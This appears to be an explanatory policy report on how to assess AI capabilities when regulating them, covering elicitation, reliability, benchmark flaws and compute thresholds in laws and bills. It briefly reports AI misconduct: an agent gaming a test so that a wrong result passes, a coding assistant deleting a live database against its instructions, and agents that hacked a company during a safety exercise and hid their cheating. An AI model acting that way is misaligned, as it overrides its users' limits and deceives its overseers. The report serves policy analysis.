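# Assessing What AI Systems Can Do When Deciding Whether to Regulate Them

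## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

Capability assessment means finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers do it before releasing a product, government institutes do it to advise ministers, and university groups do it to compare systems. Most of it now concerns general-purpose AI, which is software trained on huge quantities of text, images and other data that can attempt almost any task a user describes, from translating a letter to writing a program. Legislators hear the results as short claims, such as "AI can do the work of a junior programmer" or "AI still cannot plan." These claims usually leave out which software the speaker means, how it was set up, how often it succeeded, and whether its success had any practical effect.

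Suppose a hospital's payroll program underpays nurses on night shifts because one line of its code miscounts the hours when a shift crosses midnight. To repair it, someone has to find that line, correct it, and check that the correction broke nothing else.

### Model, scaffold, agent

The core of a trained AI system is a model, the mathematical function that training produces. A language model takes in a list of text fragments and returns a score for every fragment that might come next. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only this function as the model and treat even the software that turns its scores into readable words as part of the model's surroundings.

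A model cannot open the payroll program on its own. Someone has to add other parts to it, and the model and those parts together make a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. With a chat system, a programmer can paste in the payroll code, get back a suggested correction and do the rest by hand.

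An engineer can hand over the whole job by running the model in a loop. Software called a scaffold supplies the model with files, tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it produces and feeds back the results. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which works through many steps towards a goal. The agent might search the code for the word "shift", write a test with a shift from ten at night to six in the morning, run it, get a wrong total, change the line and run the test again.

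The statement "Claude cannot do this" could be true of Claude Fable and false of Claude Mythos, even though both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how they differ. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how the safeguards work in the earlier version: on some topics, the user receives an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who asked Fable 5 to find security holes may therefore have measured Opus 4.8.

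### Elicitation

A model can also fail a test because of how the testers ran it. An agent that gets one attempt at the payroll fault and can't run the code may well fail, while the same model may succeed if it can run tests, work for longer and try again. Evaluators' efforts to draw out a model's best performance are called elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the underlying distinction between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance).

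McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much the test set-up affects scores in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five hard sets of problems, allowed each attempt ten to a thousand times the usual amount of text processing, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. Scores rose substantially on several of the problem sets, including one in advanced mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores when allowed this much processing. A low fixed limit on processing is therefore likely to understate the abilities of the newest models most. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing with such a limit to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

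Some of this help is unrealistic, because in ordinary work nobody confirms each attempted repair, though a good set of automatic tests comes close. But the team deliberately kept its methods simple, so a determined user with a better scaffold could probably get better results from the same models.

### Capability, reliability, propensity and effect

In public debate, people tend to use "can" to mean four different things. One is capability, which is what a system can do when someone competent sets it up and asks, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. Harding and Sharadin define this more exactly, saying that a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and the definition does not require the model to have intentions.

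Whether an AI system can do a task depends partly on how reliable it has to be. If an agent repaired the payroll fault on one attempt in ten, the hospital would say that it cannot do the job. But someone who can run the agent twenty times and recognise a good repair will get at least one about 88% of the time, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). An attacker looking for a way into a computer network may need only one success, and in that case an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten can do the job.

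Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on repeated attempts and when conditions change a little. It has to be measured separately because an average score does not show it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two agents attempt ten tasks four times each. The first agent solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The second solves nine of the tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. Both could succeed in 24 of 40 attempts, a score of 60%. A manager could safely give the first agent the six tasks it always solves, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work, even though it can solve more tasks.

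Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that never succeeds scores a perfect 1. The measure deliberately rewards consistent failure because people can plan around a failure they can predict. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen considerably. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the overall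 index depends on how its parts are weighted. Still, the pattern fits cases like one they cite, in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. An agent may be able to correct the payroll line but, when the repair is awkward, tend to change the test so that the wrong total passes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group.

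They also show why propensity needs different mathematics. In the usual statistical model of a test, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases, so more ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both do harm, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a curve that peaks in an ideal middle range. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500.

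Whether capability or propensity matters more to a regulator depends on the harm in question. If the concern is a malicious user, capability matters most, because the user supplies the intention and will try to get around the model's tendencies. Propensity and reliability matter at least as much as capability when the concern is an agent that does damage while carrying out an honest request. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both capability and propensity, and describes the science of measuring either as nascent.

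A system's effect in the world is what changes because people use it. The agent may produce a correct repair that then waits three months for a reviewer while the nurses keep losing money. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence that a capability is missing. A system can also cause visible harm without being advanced, as when a chatbot that New York City's government offered to businesses gave them illegal advice.

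### Three kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For the repair job, it might consist of several hundred programs, each with a known fault, and automatic tests that check whether a repair works. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they are always a stand-in for the ability people care about. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can spot forged Ming vases by showing him only vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results are evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The fit between a test and the ability it is meant to measure is called construct validity.

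An evaluation is any structured test of a system. Evaluations include benchmarks, experts probing a model for weaknesses, simulated exercises, and trials in which some people do a task with AI and others do it without. An evaluation of the repair agent might run it on a copy of the hospital's own code and have the hospital's engineers judge the results. Evaluations like this cost more than benchmarks and are harder to repeat, but they can come much closer to the conditions of use.

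Trend extrapolation means measuring successive generations of models, fitting a line to the results and extending it. This gives an estimate for models that nobody has built yet, which a legislator drafting a law for the next five years will need. The estimate is good only if progress continues as before and the measurement still measures the same thing.

### Why there is no single level of capability

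*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no single numerical scale exists for how capable AI is. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Lewis makes the same point about footballers. Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no natural unit for the gaps between them. Benchmark scores have the same limits. A rise from 60% to 80% on a set of program repairs might change little in practice, or it might be enough for a company to stop checking the work.

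Lewis accepts that an overall ranking of models means something, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. But such a ranking cannot support a statement about size, such as "twice as capable" or "a small step". The choice of statistics also matters. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, notes that a plain average and an estimate of which skills a system has mastered are different quantities that cannot be compared directly.

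A single level is even less useful because the systems are uneven. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged", because the same system may excel at a hard task and fail at one that seems simpler. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for EU policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), observes that sceptics often point to weaknesses, such as a model that miscounts the letters in a word. It argues that anyone judging AI's potential to transform society should look at its strengths, since people can choose to use AI where it is strongest. This is persuasive for misuse and for scientific work, where the user picks the task. It is less persuasive for an agent that runs a payroll unattended, which will sooner or later face a task it does badly.

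Which tasks AI systems can do also changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that had gone unproved for decades, but they still did worse than experts on some tasks that require judgment. A claim about how capable AI is therefore has to specify a task, and preferably a date.

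### The field in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). People call models at this level frontier models. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders who test public products are not testing the strongest models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best public models by some months, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

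Legislatures have to decide on rules while the evidence is still coming in. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Advisers tend to tell legislators either that the systems are still too weak to be worth regulating or that waiting for proof of a dangerous ability is dangerous, because the proof may be the harm itself.

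## Turning "not capable enough" into a question that can be tested

Suppose a witness tells a legislative committee that AI is not yet good enough at hacking to need regulation. No test result could prove the witness wrong, because the witness hasn't defined "good enough" or "regulation". One committee member may want to ban new models and another may want a form for reporting accidents. Both could apply the statement to their own proposals, although the proposals need very different evidence.

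The committee can make the claim testable by asking six questions:

1. Which rule is the claim about?
2. What harm would the rule prevent?
3. What would an AI system have to be able to do to cause that harm, in whose hands, how reliably and at what cost?
4. What could the same people already do with existing tools?
5. When would the rule start to bind?
6. What observation would change the answer?

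### Working through the hacking claim

Suppose the bill before the committee would require developers to test each new frontier model for hacking ability and send the results to a regulator before release, but would not block any release. If the witness had a licensing scheme in mind, the evidence might be a reason not to require licences but have little bearing on this bill.

"Hacking" covers everything from guessing a neighbour's password to switching off a power station, so the committee also has to choose a specific harm to consider. Suppose it is worried about criminals who lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. To do that, an agent has to get into the hospital's network from outside, spread through it and reach the machines that hold patient records.

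The ability also depends on the user. An intelligence service already employs expert hackers and would mostly gain speed, while a criminal with ordinary computer skills would gain new abilities. Suppose the committee chooses the criminal, who can try many hospitals and doesn't need to succeed often. If an attempt costs $1,000 in computing and one in twenty works, a successful attack costs $20,000 on average, which may be much less than the ransom. If only one in 2,000 works, the average cost is $2 million and the attack probably isn't worth trying.

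The fourth question is about marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. Suppose the criminal would succeed on 1% of attempts with free hacking tools and a search engine, and on 5% if they also used the model. The model then adds four percentage points to the success rate. If the criminal would succeed on 5% of attempts with or without the model, it adds nothing, even if it looks impressive in a demonstration.

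People who agree on this definition can still disagree about whether "existing technology" includes earlier AI models. Suppose five successive models raise the criminal's success rate from 1% to 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Each model adds only one percentage point over the last, so a regulator who looked only at the latest step might approve all five, even though the fifth adds five points compared with a world without AI. Comparing a model with its predecessor makes sense when deciding on a single release, because a criminal who can't get the new model will use the old one, but the comparison with no AI is more informative when deciding whether the whole class of systems needs a rule. Both comparisons should account for any AI tools the hospital's staff use to find and close security holes.

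The claim also needs a date. A bill that passes in mid-2027 might take effect in January 2028, and it would apply to models that nobody has built yet. The witness's "not yet" describes December 2026, so it has to be restated as a forecast to be relevant to the bill.

Finally, the witness and the bill's supporters should each say in advance what would change their minds. Researchers could recruit people with ordinary computer skills, give half of them the model and have everyone attack a copy of a hospital network. The trial would have to be large. If the true success rate with the model were 5%, thirty attempts would produce no successes about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and it would take nearly 300 attempts in each group to distinguish 5% from 1% with reasonable confidence. A witness who can't name any result that would change their mind probably opposes the rule for another reason,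 such as its cost or distrust of the regulator. These can be good reasons, but evidence about the model's capabilities won't settle that disagreement.

After all this, the claim might read: "In January 2028, a person with ordinary computer skills, using the best public model at $1,000 an attempt, will break into a typical hospital network in fewer than one in twenty attempts, and hardly more often than without the model." Researchers could check that, but it is a weaker argument against the bill than the original seemed to be, because the bill's purpose is to find out whether such statements are true.

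Some evidence already bears on this question. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own risk framework, in one of its models. The announcement doesn't show that the model has these capabilities or that an ordinary criminal could use them. It is still a good reason to require tests, though on its own it would be a poor reason to ban the model.

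### The evidence that different rules need

Whether a rule is warranted therefore depends on what kind of rule it is. Process rules require developers to report, test or keep records, but leave them free to build and release what they like. Substantive rules restrict what people may build, release or use. Uncertainty about what systems can do can justify a process rule, because the rule produces information, but a substantive rule needs some evidence that the thing it restricts would do harm.

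Opponents of one kind of rule sometimes support the other. The policy writer Dean Ball (2025) drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, whose stated aims include ensuring transparency in frontier AI systems and avoiding "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". Someone could consistently hold that AI is too weak to justify a licence but that its developers should disclose what they are doing.

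In 2025, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would set up a federal testing programme so that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". Within 360 days, the programme would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the bill because testing would inform later action. The programme would produce evidence about capabilities after the first rule and before the next one.

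Incident reporting needs even less. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked possible AI security measures, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Systems for sharing threat information and incident reports came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. That ranking supports building such systems, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require companies to use them.

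For each rule, the table lists the capability evidence a legislator could reasonably ask for before supporting it and a finding that would weaken the case for it.

| Rule | Capability evidence it needs | Finding that would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | People use the systems in places where failure or misuse could do serious harm. Nobody has to show a dangerous ability. | Existing reporting channels already catch these incidents. |
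| Publishing safety plans and test results | The systems are improving in areas that matter to the public, and outsiders can't judge them without the developers' information. | The useful information is already public. |
| Testing before release | A dangerous ability is plausible in the next models, and tests could detect it. | Thorough tests of stronger systems find no sign of the ability. |
| Required safeguards, such as blocking certain requests | Models have the ability or are close to it, and the safeguard reduces what users can do with it. | Users do just as well with existing tools, or easily get round the safeguard. |
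| Licensing, with official approval before release | Some models in the covered class would do serious harm if released, and reviewers can tell which ones. | Tests can't separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. |
| Prohibition | Systems with the ability would do severe harm that safeguards and licences would not prevent, and the law's definition picks out those systems. | A milder rule controls the harm, or the definition also covers harmless systems. |

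More capable AI does not automatically strengthen the case for the measure in every row. The case for licensing depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the power of the models, because a reviewer who can't recognise a dangerous model will approve some dangerous models and delay harmless ones. A testing duty also changes from a process requirement into a substantive restriction if the developer has to wait for the regulator to accept the results.

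### Why laws count computation

A legislature worried about dangerous abilities still has to say which companies must obey the law. Drink-driving laws deal with a similar problem by limiting blood alcohol, which police can measure, as a proxy for bad driving. AI laws mostly use as their proxy the amount of computation that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

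California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after a dispute partly about whether computation was the right thing to measure. The state enacted a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as in force in September 2026 and a US executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as revoked. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, gives the trigger for the federal testing bill.

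| Law or bill | Training computation | Other conditions | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Transparency reports and incident reports; the larger developers also publish a safety framework |
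| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| S. 2938 (2025 bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition, which Congress must approve | Federal testing programme |

The EU and Californian figures also have different legal effects. The EU Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", defined by comparison with the most advanced models, and presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them. A developer above that threshold can argue that its model is an exception. Under SB 53, the amount of computation is part of the definition of a frontier model, so arguing that a model is weak does not exempt it.

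Anyone can estimate which side of these lines a model falls on. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text comes in fragments called tokens. To make a prediction for one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. This gives

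training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The model would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to cross California's.

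The estimate can be badly wrong if it uses the wrong number of parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Later rounds of training add to the total, and SB 53 explicitly includes them.

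### When computation and capability come apart

Better training methods reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2029 and fall below the EU's threshold in 2030. The halving rate is illustrative, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same result. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, so it can be too strict for those models while being too lax for capable models trained with less computation.

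Developers can also use computation after training, while the model is working on a problem, and this raised scores in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many times. The second model falls below every threshold in the table. None of the threshold regimes that Ansari reviews imposes duties based on computation at run time.

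Ansari also describes three ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model that someone has already trained. A rule can prevent some of this by counting all the computation used to make a model, including any earlier models it was built from. It can't count run-time computation this way, because that depends on how each customer uses the model.

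Hooker, whose criticism Ansari summarises, goes further and argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable and doesn't always run in the same direction. If that is right, raising or lowering the computation threshold won't fix the law.

The main reply is that a computation threshold is practical. A developer can calculate its training computation before it starts, so it knows whether the law will apply, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator can check the figure against data-centre records, and a university lab or small company can be sure that it is exempt. Ansari reports that even sympathetic writers, such as Pistillo and colleagues, want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside the threshold, and concludes that computation is useful as a first screen. These advantages are a good reason to use computation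 to decide which developers must run tests, but a much weaker reason to treat a large training run as proof of danger, and they do not solve the run-time problem.

### Writing a capability into law

A legislature could instead base the law on the ability itself. In the hospital example, the law might apply to any model that lets people without hacking training break into a standard test network in more than 5% of attempts. The legislature would have to name a body to build the network and set the tools, computing power and number of attempts allowed, because all of these affect the score. It would also have to specify when developers must repeat the test, since a new scaffold can give an old model new abilities. Several developers already use similar thresholds in their safety policies.

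A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely than a computation threshold, but it is harder to administer. A developer may train a costly model before learning that the law covers it. If a high score brings extra duties, the developer also has a reason not to look hard for the model's best performance. The test will become outdated as models improve, so the legislature probably has to let an agency update it, and elected members then no longer decide exactly where the line is. A two-stage law avoids some of these problems by using computation to decide who must test and the test results to decide who has further duties.

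The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses both kinds of trigger. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

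Small changes in such wording can change which systems are banned. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would ban a system that only equalled human performance, while a ban limited to systems that exceed human performance would not cover it.

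The bill goes further by banning systems that show any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

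These traits are much harder to test than the hospital example. The word "automate" doesn't specify how much of the work a system must do or how often it must succeed. A simple program that runs a queue of experiments overnight automates part of AI research, and programmers have used such programs for decades. The problem with deception is that almost any language model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. The sponsors are presumably more worried about propensity, meaning whether systems mislead people unasked. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement referred to an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating. A ban on the capacity to deceive would cover both those agents and a chatbot that can write a villain's dialogue.

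Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the frontier systems companies are developing today. It cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the traits listed in the bill. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases and that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

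Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. This answers the fear that the bill would shut down AI in general, but not Reason's point about frontier models. Sanders comes closer to accepting that point. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On that view, the bill is meant to stop work on the strongest current systems, and Reason's objection is as much a disagreement about policy as a complaint about drafting.

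Even people who share the purpose face the drafting problem. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which Reason notes uses the term once and never defines it. A drafter could replace "greatly accelerate" with a number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A law could set its limit at double the rate of some earlier period, but the regulator would need the developer's internal records to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI.

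## Reading benchmark scores

Most claims about what AI systems can do reach a legislature as a percentage. The percentage means little unless legislators know how the testers got it. If a company reports that its programming agent scores 65% on a benchmark, a campaigner might quote the figure to show that the agent is powerful, while a lobbyist might reply that it fails a third of the time.

### How testers produce a score

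Until early 2026, AI developers commonly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests.

A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks people choose to include. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with vague instructions or unfair tests, which tends to raise scores. Testers sometimes drop more tasks later. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems. An agent that solved 334 tasks would score 70% out of 477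 but 67% out of 500.

The prompt and scaffold can matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The computer the agent works on also affects the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model scored 6 points higher on the same tasks under the most generous limits on memory and processing power than under the strictest. Some agents start a job by installing large software packages, and under a tight memory limit they crash before writing any code.

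Testers also decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed. An agent with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores 30% on average when it gets one attempt per task. With five attempts, it scores about 83% if one success is enough (1 − 0.7⁵) and about 0.2% if all five must succeed (0.3⁵). A company could truthfully report any of these figures.

A benchmark score also depends on how the work is marked. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI had engineers check 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Lax tests cause the opposite error by passing incomplete repairs. Raising the pass mark also lowers the score for the same work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a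 benchmark of 50 professional tax assignments, the best model passes only 10.8% of attempts, but an attempt has to reach 95% on the marking scheme to pass.

Finally, a comparison with people depends on which people, and on how the testers treat them. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 written by humans, without telling them who wrote what. The projects had originally accepted all 47 human-written changes, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

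### Sampling error

Even a well-run test covers only a sample of the tasks that people care about. If an agent solves 65 of 100 tasks, the standard error, which is roughly how far the score would move if the testers drew another 100 tasks of the same kind, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured success rate, from 56% to 74%. Ranges calculated this way contain the agent's true success rate about 95 times in 100.

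Suppose a rival scores 70%, five points more than the first agent. If the two agents attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so the rival's lead could easily be luck. The testers would need about 670 tasks per agent to make a lead of that size clear. Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but 100 is still too few. Even if the rival solved every task the first agent solved and five more, the lead could be luck, because when two equally good agents differ on five tasks, one of them will solve all five one time in 16.

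Many published differences are this size. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. When Epoch AI tested one model on it with different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the tax benchmark, the top three models scored 10.8%, 9.6% and 9.2% on 50 assignments, so their order is weak evidence of which is best.

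This margin of 4.8 points applies when a score is used to estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is nearly always what a legislator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from accuracy on a fixed set of questions, according to ExecutiveGov. Differences in set-up add further uncertainty. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on tests of programming agents unless the set-ups are known to match.

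### Construct validity, contamination and saturation

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Reading 60% on SWE-bench Verified as "this agent can fix 60% of real bugs" assumes that any change that passes the tests is good enough to use. In METR's March 2026 study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the bug.

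That is evidence of weak construct validity, but not of a limit on what the agents can do. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review, and METR expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The study also covers only three projects, and its newest model dates from 2025. An outsider can run the same kind of check on any benchmark by asking people who work in the field whether they would accept a sample of the answers marked correct.

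Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its tasks and solutions are public. In February 2026, OpenAI reported using GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes describing the change.

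Anyone with access to a model can test it on the same questions. A stronger check is to write new tasks of the same kind, keep them private and see whether the score drops. Reading the agents' logs also helps, because answers can leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

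OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Checks like this don't require a large company. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

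Saturation happens when the leading systems score so close to a test's ceiling that the test can't distinguish them. The ceiling is often below 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the best score in 2020 was 43.9%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%, and since 2024 the frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%. An outsider can spot saturation by estimating the share of faulty questions and checking whether the leading systems' scores differ by more than the margin of error.

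Models can approach a benchmark's maximum score quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Fable 5, released the same year. The tier could still separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%, but it had little room left to measure improvement in later models.

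### Do rules rest on worn-out tests?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that saturation undermines regulation. They say that the EU's AI Act and the UK's testing regime depend "at some level" on benchmark results, so a system could win approval with a high score on a test that no longer measures much. In their model, the power of a question to separate leading systems is

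φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how much developers or models have already been exposed to the question. φ peaks when difficulty equals ability and falls on either side. As systems improve, only hard questions still distinguish between them. Few experts can write such questions, so each new generation of tests costs more than the last.

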